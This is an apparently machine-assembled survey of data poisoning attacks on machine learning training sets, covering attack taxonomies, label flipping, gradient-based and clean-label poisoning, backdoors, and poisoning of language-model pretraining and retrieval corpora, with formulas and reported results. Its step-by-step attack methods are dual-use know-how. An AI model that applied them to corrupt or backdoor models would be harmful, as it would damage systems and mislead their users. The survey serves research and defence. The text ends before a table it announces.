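# Data Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Training Sets

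## What data poisoning is and how attacks are classified

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to tamper with the model itself, its code or the computers it runs on. Attackers can poison the data because much of it comes from outside the organisation that trains the model, such as web pages, emails that users have marked as spam, and malware samples that strangers upload. Honest mistakes, such as careless labels, can also damage a model, but the term "poisoning" implies that an adversary chose the errors.

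### How a model is fitted to data

A model is a function $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. The training set holds pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, for instance a photograph and the name of what it shows. A loss function $\ell$ scores how far the model's output is from the label, and training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

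$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For a language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text and $y_i$ is the text that follows it, so the labels come from the documents themselves.

Each example contributes one term to this sum, and the formula treats an attacker's terms the same as any others. The simplest model is a single number $c$, predicted for every input. Under squared loss, the best $c$ is the mean of the labels. If nine honest labels all equal 10 and an attacker adds a tenth label, $p$, training yields $c = (90 + p)/10$. The attacker can therefore make the model output 25 by submitting $p = 160$.

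Real systems are harder to manipulate, partly because their inputs and labels have a limited range. If no label could exceed 20, the same attacker could move $c$ only from 10 to 11. But a flexible model makes some attacks easier. A network with millions of parameters can fit a few strange examples without changing much elsewhere, which suits an attacker who wants to cause one particular error without visible side effects.

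### The attack as a two-level problem

In choosing $p$, the attacker solved one optimisation problem with another inside it. The general form is

$$\max_{D_p \in \Delta} \; A\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(D_p) \in \arg\min_\theta \; L\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_p;\, \theta\big)$$

In the inner problem, the victim trains a model on the clean data $D_{\text{clean}}$ together with the poison $D_p$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison whose resulting parameters score best on an attack objective $A$. The set $\Delta$ contains the manipulations the attacker can make, which may be limited, for example, by a cap on the number of poisoned examples or on how visibly each image may change.

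*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, shows how different choices of $A$ produce different attacks. To degrade a model's overall performance, the attacker maximises its loss on clean validation examples, which the victim wants to keep low. To cause specific errors, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses, one on ordinary validation examples, to keep the model accurate enough to escape notice, and one on the target inputs, paired with the labels the attacker wants. A backdoor attack has the same objective, except that the target inputs also carry a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes targeted poisoning as a min-min problem because the attacker and the victim are both minimising.

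For simple models, the attacker can work out how the trained parameters respond to a small change in the poison and use this to improve the poison step by step. For deep networks, an exact solution would require computing gradients back through the victim's entire training run, which *Witches' Brew* (2020) calls intractable. Practical attacks therefore take shortcuts, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most of them as heuristics for this one problem. In the crudest, the attacker skips optimisation, fixes a trigger by hand, attaches the wanted label to examples that contain it, and leaves training to connect the two. Such attacks need little computation, though Cinà and colleagues warn that they may also be weaker and easier to detect. The formula is thus better read as a definition of the strongest possible attack than as a method for finding it, and a defence that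 stops one heuristic may not stop the best $D_p$.

### What the attacker wants

The usual reference for classifying attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of the goals come from computer security: breaking down availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. For systems that generate text or images, it adds a fourth, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions on what the system will produce.

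| Kind of poisoning | What goes wrong in the trained model | Place in the NIST scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Quality drops on ordinary inputs in general | Availability |
| Targeted | One chosen input, or a few, get the attacker's output | Integrity |
| Subpopulation | One group of inputs gets wrong outputs | Integrity, as a form of targeted poisoning |
| Backdoor | Inputs that contain the trigger get the attacker's output | Integrity |

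Cinà and colleagues illustrate the differences with a road sign classifier. Availability poisoning shifts the boundary between classes so that the model classifies stop signs in general as speed limits. Targeted poisoning bends the boundary around a single stop sign, so that only that sign is misclassified. With a backdoor, the model classifies every stop sign correctly unless the trigger is on it. A subpopulation attack on the same classifier might cause errors on stop signs photographed at night, including in photographs the attacker has never seen. The attacker's goal also determines how easily the victim will notice. Vassilev and colleagues note that routine accuracy measurements usually expose availability poisoning, but errors confined to one input or to a secret trigger barely affect them.

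Academic usage departs from this scheme in several places. Many papers call availability poisoning "indiscriminate" poisoning, and Cinà and colleagues, whose framework inspired the NIST categories, use the two terms interchangeably. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) distinguishes them, reserving "availability attack" for slight changes to the entire training set. A reader comparing results has to check which sense applies, because the attacker may control 100% of the data in one paper and 3% in another. The word "availability" also fits these attacks loosely, since in computer security it means that users can access a service promptly. "Sponge" poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues mention, does fit that older meaning because it makes a model slow rather than inaccurate.

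*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies all data poisoning as a breach of integrity, whatever its effect, because the attacker has tampered with the data. The NIST scheme instead classifies poisoning by its effect on the model. NIST also uses "poisoning" to cover both data poisoning and model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly or sends corrupted updates to a jointly trained model.

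### What the attacker can do, and when

An attacker with full control over some training examples can invent both inputs and labels. In label flipping, the attacker can change only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can change only the inputs, and each example keeps a label that a human checker would accept. NIST lists clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity, which makes sense because this limit on the attacker's capability is compatible with either goal. The restriction is realistic. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus software or another outside process decides whether to label it malicious.

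Attacks also differ in how much of the training data they change. According to Cinà and colleagues, some studies of availability poisoning assume an attacker who changes a small fraction of the examples heavily, while others assume one who changes all of them slightly. They consider the second assumption very demanding because few outsiders control most of a training set.

Attacks can be classified by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send the model queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box results describe the worst case and are useful mainly for testing defences. Queries help little if the victim hasn't trained the model yet, and most black-box poisoning relies on a surrogate model. The attacker trains the surrogate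 on similar data, optimises the poison against it, and hopes the poison also works on the victim's model. The attacker may also need to know the exact test input, since poison built for one photograph of a sign may have no effect on how the model classifies another photograph of the same sign.

The stage of training decides which data an attacker has to reach. A developer may train a classifier from scratch on collected data, adapt an existing model to a smaller dataset (fine-tuning), or hand the whole job to a contractor, who could then be the attacker. Language models usually go through a longer sequence:

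- Pretraining: the model learns to predict the next token, a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web.
- Supervised fine-tuning: developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers.
- Preference training: people or other models rank alternative answers, and developers train the model towards the kind that ranks higher.

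The last two stages make up post-training. Their datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus but can also have many contributors, and Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations of poisoning in both.

### Where poisoning stops

In an evasion attack, unlike in poisoning, the attacker changes an input after training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe the standard form as imperceptible changes to test-time inputs by someone with no access to the training data. Backdoor attacks fall between poisoning and evasion because the attacker plants a trigger during training and must later get it into an input. They need this extra access but are more flexible than targeted poisoning. *Witches' Brew* observes that targeted poisoning commits the attacker to particular inputs in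 advance, whereas a trigger also works on inputs the attacker had not chosen beforehand.

Planting text for a deployed model to look up is also distinct from training data poisoning, although researchers often call it poisoning. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. A false document in the collection can control the answer without altering the model's parameters. NIST classifies this "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions or content in material that a model reads while in use. Deleting the planted document ends the attack, whereas deleting a poisoned training example does not change a model that has already learned from it.

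### Measuring the poison and its effect

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents in a training set, and the poisoning rate is the percentage of the set that is poisoned. Fifty poisoned images in a set of 50,000 give a rate of 0.1%. For text, the rate depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens, since a few long documents can make up a small share of the documents but a much larger share of the tokens.

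A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the training data as language models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed amount of computing power is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues that a model with 520 billion parameters calls for some 11 trillion tokens, or about 21 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens. A hundred poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would be 0.0005% of those tokens, or 0.00005% for a model ten times larger. Larger models would be better protected if attacks needed a fixed share of the data, but experiments in which about 250 documents sufficed at several model sizes suggest that attacks need a fixed number of documents instead.

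Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If a backdoored model gives the attacker's intended output for 150 of 200 inputs containing the trigger, the rate is 75%. The rate means little unless the reader also knows how often the same output appears without the trigger and how well the model still performs its ordinary task.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

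$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options each time. Researchers use a rise in perplexity on ordinary text to show that poison has damaged a model. They can also flag training documents with unusually high perplexity as suspect.

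### Origins, up to 2012

Theorists studied the problem before anyone had a practical attack. In the 1980s Leslie Valiant, and then Michael Kearns and Ming Li, studied "malicious noise", in which an adversary has a fixed chance of being able to replace each training example with anything they choose. They found a strict limit on how much of this noise a learner could tolerate.

Working attacks came from computer security. In 2006 Perdisci and colleagues misled Polygraph, a system that derived signatures for network worms from features common to suspicious traffic. They generated suspicious-looking traffic with fake common features, and the system based its signatures on those features. Vassilev and colleagues call this the first known poisoning attack, while Cinà and colleagues list it alongside two other papers from the same year.

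In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters by writing spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on this spam would start to block legitimate messages. For example, a word that occurs in 100 of 1,000 legitimate emails and 10 of 1,000 spam emails is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker adds 100 emails containing the word, all correctly labelled as spam, it then occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam emails, or 10% of each class, and no longer suggests that a message is legitimate. If this happens to enough words, users can no longer rely on the filter.

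These attacks exploited quirks of particular systems. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a general-purpose learning method, which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin between them. They took an image of a handwritten digit, mislabeled it, and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that most increased the trained classifier's loss on validation data. In their example runs, with 100 training images, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the wrong label alone did.

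The result was striking, but the conditions favoured the attacker. One image was about 1% of that tiny training set, results varied widely between runs, and the attacker knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues called a generally unrealistic assumption. The lasting contribution was the method of treating poison as something to optimise. According to a survey by Cinà and colleagues, another group posed the choice of which labels to flip as a two-level problem in the same year, and the first targeted and backdoor poisoning attacks followed in 2017.

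## Lowering a model's overall accuracy

The damage a few poisoned examples can do to a model's accuracy depends on how far each one can shift the model. Suppose that five negative examples sit at −1 on a line and five positive examples at +1. A simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between the means of the two classes, at 0, and labels everything above it positive. An attacker adds one example at +11 and labels it negative. The mean of the negatives becomes (−5 + 11)/6 = 1, and the boundary moves to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, where the positives are. If the added example were slightly further out, the classifier would misclassify all five positives.

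If no value can exceed +3, one poisoned example moves the mean of the negatives only to (−5 + 3)/6 = −1/3 and the boundary to 1/3, so the classifier still gets every honest example right. To push the boundary to 1 under this cap, the attacker needs five poisoned examples, as many as there are honest negatives.

### Label flipping

An attacker who can change labels but not inputs is weaker still. Relabelling one of the five positives as negative moves the boundary only to 1/6, because the flipped example stays among the clean data, too close to move the boundary far. The attacker can still choose which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an algorithm by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that most increase the error of a support vector machine, the widest-margin classifier that Biggio and colleagues attacked.

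Flipped labels reduce the accuracy of linear classifiers somewhat and that of neural networks very little. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) reports tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. When mislabelled images equal in number to 3% of the clean training data were added, logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost 1.52 percentage points of accuracy. A small fully connected network lost 0.05 points, and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, lost 0.01. Even with as many mislabelled images as clean ones, the two networks lost only about 0.1 points each. The 3% test changed labels by a fixed rule, so a better choice of flips might reduce accuracy somewhat more.

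### Following the gradient

An attacker who also controls the inputs can search for the most damaging one, as Biggio and colleagues did with their mislabelled digit. Finding which change to the input raises the validation loss is difficult because the poisoned example affects that loss only through the trained parameters.

The solution uses a property of finished training: at the best parameters $\theta^*$, the gradient of the training loss $L$ is zero. If the attacker moves a poisoned input $x_p$ slightly, the gradient is no longer zero, and the parameters have to shift until it is. For a smooth loss, the size of that shift is

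$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx_p} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\, \partial x_p}$$

Multiplying this by the slope of the validation loss with respect to $\theta$ gives the attacker the direction in which to move the poisoned point. The derivative formula can be checked on a model that predicts the same number $c$ for every input. With ten labels and $L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (c - y_i)^2$, the second derivative with respect to $c$ is 10, and the mixed derivative with respect to $c$ and the poisoned label $p$ is −1. The formula gives $dc/dp = 1/10$, which matches the result of differentiating $c = (90 + p)/10$ directly.

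A support vector machine's boundary depends only on the training examples that are on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. Biggio and colleagues differentiated the equations that hold for the examples exactly on the edge to find how those examples' weights and the boundary's position change when the poisoned point moves. The calculation is valid only while the same examples stay on the edge, so the attack takes small steps and retrains the classifier after each one. In one run, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1. With a linear classifier, the validation loss had no upper limit as the point moved outwards, as in the uncapped midpoint example, so the researchers had to impose a limit.

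This method doesn't scale to neural networks. Inverting the matrix of second derivatives takes memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters and time proportional to the cube. The calculation also assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, which rarely happens with a network. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice et al., 2017) replaces the exact optimum with a fixed number of training steps, between 60 and 200, and differentiates through those steps in reverse order. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the attack recomputes them by running the training updates backwards.

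On spam filters trained on 100 emails, the attack raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25%, when poison made up 15% of the training data. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error of logistic regression and did far more damage than random label flips. Poison optimised against one linear classifier worked about as well on the other, but it had less effect on the network.

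### Why deep networks resist

Those training sets were very small. Lu and colleagues found that both the 2012 and the 2017 attacks weakened as the training set grew, even when the poison was kept at 3% of the clean data. On the full MNIST training set, the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours to prepare poison for the convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points.

Their own attack trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, leaving the labels unchanged. It produces all the poisoned images at once, so poisoning more of them takes no extra time. Against the same convolutional network, the attack took 75 hours and lowered accuracy from 99.13% to 98.02%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from 94.95% to 89.41%. These losses are modest given that the attacker knows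 the training data and the model's design.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether the attacks were poorly optimised or whether something prevents poison from doing more damage. They asked because overwriting the convolutional network's parameters directly had lowered its accuracy by 24.78 points, even though this changed the parameters less than the 2022 poison had. Harmful parameters therefore existed close to the original ones, but the poison had failed to produce them.

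They call a set of target parameters $\theta$ reachable if some poison makes the total gradient zero there, so that training could settle at $\theta$:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(\theta) = 0$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are average gradients, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means a poisoning rate of 50%. In least-squares regression with unbounded inputs, a single example can produce a gradient of any size, so an attacker can reach any target with a tiny $\varepsilon$.

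Logistic regression is different. The product of $\theta$ with one example's gradient can't fall below about −0.28. If the target model classifies a poisoned example correctly and with confidence, that example produces almost no gradient, and if the example lies close to the boundary, its product with $\theta$ is small. Whatever the poison looks like, the attacker needs at least

$$\tau = \max\left(\frac{\theta \cdot g_{\text{clean}}(\theta)}{0.28},\; 0\right)$$

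poisoned examples per clean one. If the numerator is 0.14, for instance, the attacker needs one poisoned example for every two clean ones. The numerator is positive when scaling up the target's parameters would increase the loss on clean data, as it would for a model that is confidently wrong. A similar bound applies to neural networks, but there it is only a necessary condition, and a budget above it may still fail.

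The same paper introduces an attack called gradient cancelling. It first picks harmful target parameters by direct overwriting, then adjusts poisoned inputs until their gradient cancels the gradient of the clean data at those parameters. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed with poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | Generator network (2022) | Gradient cancelling (2023) |
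|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 | 13.73 |

Poor optimisation therefore explains a good part of the small losses in 2022. Staying below the threshold also doesn't make a model safe. For the ResNet-18 target, Lu and colleagues estimated $\tau$ at 1.29, or 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, yet 3% was enough to remove 13.73 points. The threshold is the amount of poison at which an attacker can reproduce one particular set of parameters exactly, and an attacker who only wants a bad model doesn't need to do that. The estimate also uses the two-class formula, which gives a figure about four times higher than the bound they could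 prove for ten classes.

Part of the attack's effect came from values outside the range found in clean images. When the researchers clipped the poison to that range, the convolutional network's accuracy loss fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points with 3% poison, and logistic regression's fell from 63.83 to 26.77 points with 10% poison. The capped midpoint example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Attackers accept similar limits when they design poison to pass outlier filters.

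### Unlearnable examples

If an attacker can alter every training example, no clean data remains to counteract the poison. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed using this to protect data. People would add faint noise to their photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on them without permission learns nothing useful.

To make the noise, they trained a network for a few steps, changed each image slightly in the direction that lowered its training loss, and repeated the two stages until the network made few errors. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of its range, a change too small for people to see. Unlike the noise in evasion attacks, which raises the loss, this noise makes the images so easy to fit that the network can reach a low loss without learning much about what they show. In a second version, every image in a class gets the same noise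 pattern, and the network learns to recognise the pattern.

When the noise covered all of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.77% to 19.93%, where random guessing would give 10%. With noise on 40% of the images, accuracy was 93.10%, and with noise on 80% it was still 86.85%. Training on only the remaining clean 20% gave 84.30%, so the treated images added almost nothing, but they didn't undo what the network learned from the clean ones.

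The method is thus better at withholding one owner's data than at disabling a model. Huang and colleagues treated the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset that also included 10,525 other people. The trained model recognised the 50 in clean photographs 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But a system that judges whether two photographs show the same person still worked fairly well on the 50, because it had learned general facial features from the untreated faces.

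A trainer can also recover much of the accuracy lost to the noise. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately perturbed inputs, brought CIFAR-10 accuracy back up to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded with noise that also minimises the loss under adversarial training. However, owners can't change the noise in copies that others have already made of their photographs, while trainers can wait for a better method of overcoming it.

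Protecting text is harder. Earlier methods planted words that correlate with a class label, which works for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, but instruction-following data has open-ended answers instead of classes. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite the prompts in a dataset while leaving the answers unchanged. They fine-tuned a stand-in model on each rewritten batch and rewarded the rewriter according to how badly the stand-in did on clean held-out data. They also penalized the rewriter for changing the meaning or producing unnatural text. They measured the damage directly because a pretrained model can fit easy examples without losing what it already knows.

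Zhao and colleagues report that the rewriting consistently impaired fine-tuning across six datasets and nine language models. They assume the trainer can mix in clean text from elsewhere. This is probably the most important test for a method of this kind, because the image version quickly loses its effect when only part of the training data is altered.

### Degrading a language model

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text and inserted poison at a controlled share of the tokens, $\varepsilon$. The poison consisted of chat exchanges in which the reply was gibberish or, in separate runs, French. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and training schedule, and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed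 a power law:

$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly damage grows. Doubling the poison multiplies $\Delta$ by $2^a$, which is 4 if $a = 2$ but only 2 if $a = 1$.

For smooth models, the predicted exponent is $a = 2$. In the single-number model, let the clean labels equal 10 and a share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned labels equal 20. Training gives $c = 10 + 10\varepsilon$, so the squared error on clean labels is $100\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.01 with 1% poison and 0.04 with 2%. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison, but near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance moved. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the losses are smooth and the clean model sits at a proper minimum.

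Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers. They propose that heavy-tailed data, in which rare and extreme examples carry much of the information, could be responsible. Suppose a learner caps the influence of any example at $u$. The cap discards some real information, which causes an error proportional to $u^{-\beta}$, while poison can cause an error proportional to $\varepsilon u^{\gamma}$. A higher cap reduces the first error and increases the second. The two balance when $u$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and squaring the resulting error gives

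$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta + \gamma}$$

With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the exponent is 1. As the tails get lighter, $\beta$ grows and $a$ returns to 2.

In an exactly solvable regression model, the exponent $a$ also depended on the amount of data per parameter. For one choice of tail, $a$ was 1 with ample data and 1/2 when data and parameters grew in proportion. With few clean examples per parameter, a single poisoned example can dominate a parameter, and at $a = 1/2$, cutting the poisoning rate to a quarter only halves the damage.

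The link to real language models is more speculative. Ordinary pretraining has no explicit cap of this kind, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as one, since training is slow in directions where the loss is nearly flat. They found a heavy tail of such directions in a model with 168 million parameters, and they describe the overall link as a modelling hypothesis. Stopping training before the minimum could also explain the exponents more simply. It adds a linear term in $\varepsilon$, and over a narrow range of rates a linear term plus a quadratic one looks much like a power between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues considered the linear term and judged that it couldn't account for the exponents in their larger models.

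The values of $C$ and $a$ for one model cannot be applied to another, because both drifted during training and were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training run. The experiments also used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor research, and very low rates remain untested. The law relates general damage to the poison's share of the tokens, whereas backdoors appear to need a fixed number of documents. If that difference holds at commercial scale, anyone trying to degrade commercial models would have to produce more poison as training corpora grow.

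## Changing chosen predictions with correctly labelled data

Changing a model's output for one input takes far fewer poisoned examples than lowering its overall accuracy. If the attacker controls the labels, the simplest method is to add that input to the training set with the wrong label. A flexible network will memorise the example and repeat the error, but anyone who checks the labels can see the mistake.

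Clean-label poisoning avoids this obstacle and may not even require tampering. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), which is mainly about what can still be learned under such attacks, gives the example of a company that spreads favourable but truthful articles about itself. A sentiment classifier trained on them may associate the company's name with praise. Attacks on image classifiers can be much more precise, because tiny changes to an image's pixels can greatly change how a network represents it.

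### Feature collision

An image classifier has two parts. A feature extractor $\phi$ turns the image into a list of numbers, called its features, and a last layer separates the classes with a linear boundary in the space of those features. Developers often take an extractor that someone else trained on a large dataset and train only the last layer on their own images. This is a form of transfer learning, which means reusing a model trained for one task in another task.

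Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked this arrangement. The attacker picks a target $t$, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image $b$, such as a photograph of a dog, and looks for a poisoned image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, so a human labeller sees a dog and labels it as one. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

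An example with two features shows why this works. Suppose the training set has dogs at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and fish at (4, 0) and (4, 2). The boundary with the widest margin is the vertical line $x = 2$. The target fish, which isn't in the training set, is at (3, 3), on the fish side. The attacker adds a dog photograph with the same features as the target. Training has to move the boundary to keep all the dogs on one side, and the widest-margin line becomes $x - y = 1$. The boundary has turned by 45 degrees, and the target is now on the dog side, although every training example is still on the correct side.

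Shafahi and colleagues trained the last layer of a network on 900 dog and 900 fish photographs and used each of 1,099 test photographs as a target. Adding one poisoned image to the training set was enough to get the target misclassified every time. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, but test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions were ideal for the attacker, who knew the feature extractor exactly. The last layer also had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could always fit the poison, and they note that 100% success isn't generally possible.

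The attack weakens when the victim retrains the whole network. In the sketch, training can then move the poison's features back to the other dogs and leave the boundary at $x = 2$. The poison works because a flaw in the extractor gives a dog image the features of a fish, and training on that image with its correct label fixes the flaw. When Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network with CIFAR-10, the boundary barely moved and the poison's features returned to its own class. To keep the poison's features close to the target's, they blended a copy of the target at 30% opacity into each of 50 poisoned images. The network then classified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts, although it had started from pretrained weights.

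### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also tends to fail if the attacker doesn't know the victim's extractor, because two images with the same features in one network may have different features in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, placed several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. In the sketch, the target at (3, 3) is midway between dog photographs at (3, 1) and (3, 5), so any straight line that puts both photographs on the dog side puts the target there too.

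More generally, a linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label must give the same label to any weighted average of their features. The "convex polytope" attack therefore looks for poisons $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and weights $c_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(t)\|^2}, \qquad c_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j} c_{ij} = 1$$

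Here $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ are the extractors of $m$ surrogate networks, and a limit on pixel changes keeps each poison looking like its base image.

Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogate networks to alter five ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, aiming to make the victim classify a chosen frog image as a ship. When the victim trained only its last layer, the attack succeeded about half the time or more against most networks, while feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time. When the victim trained every layer, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Applying the attack's objective to several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% for victims whose architecture was among the surrogates.

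This search can stop with the target just inside the ring of poisons, where a small difference between networks can push it out again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixes every weight at $1/k$, which places the target at the centre. The success rate rose by about 7 percentage points when the victim trained only the last layer and by 27 points when it trained the whole network. Preparation time fell from more than 16 hours to about an hour and a half, because the attack no longer had to search for the weights.

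Using more poisoned images also raised the success rate, from 28% with three to 58% with ten in a shorter run of the attack. Aghakhani and colleagues then aimed five poisoned images at the average features of five photographs of the same car. The attack worked on about half of the photographs taken from other angles, at least 16 percentage points more than when they had used one photograph. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to know the exact test image, but still needs photographs of the object.

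### Simulating the victim's training

To poison a network trained from scratch, the attacker can't rely on a fixed extractor and has to predict how the poison will affect training. The back-gradient attack of 2017 differentiated through 60 to 200 training steps. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulated only two:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1)$$

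$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \eta\, \nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean and poisoned images together, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model gives the target the attacker's label. The last formula changes the poisoned images $X_p$ so that $L_{\text{adv}}$ is lower after the two steps.

Huang and colleagues argue that the first few simulated training steps contain most of the useful gradient, and that a longer simulation would overfit the poison to one training run. They averaged the gradient over 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training and restarted each surrogate from new random weights when it finished training, so the poison had to work at any stage and from any starting point.

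When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, poisoning about 25 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 succeeded every time. When the victim trained from scratch, poisoning 1% of the images (500) succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes. Feature collision failed every time in the same setting. The successful poisons weren't close to the target in feature space, so their effect didn't depend on a collision. They also worked more than 15% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5% against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training settings.

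### Matching gradients

Simulating training for so many networks is expensive. *Witches' Brew* estimates that poisoning ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, with MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Its own method needs only one trained network. The attacker computes $g_t$, the gradient that the target would produce if it were in the training set with the wrong label. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images, which keep their correct labels, until the sum of their gradients, $g_p$, points in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

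$$B = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

Suppose $g_t = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (4, 3)$. Their dot product is 24 and both have length 5, so $B = 1 - 24/25 = 0.04$. A small training step that reduces the loss on the poisons also moves the model towards misclassifying the target. It is 96% as effective as a step of the same length chosen for that purpose.

If the gradient of the whole training set stays aligned with $g_t$ and the steps are small enough, ordinary training keeps lowering the attacker's loss. However, the attacker creates this alignment at only one set of parameters, and it isn't guaranteed to hold at others. The alignment held in a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, but in one trained on clean data the two gradients pointed in opposing directions.

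The table shows how often each attack succeeded against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch with 1% poison, averaged over ten targets and eight victim models per target.

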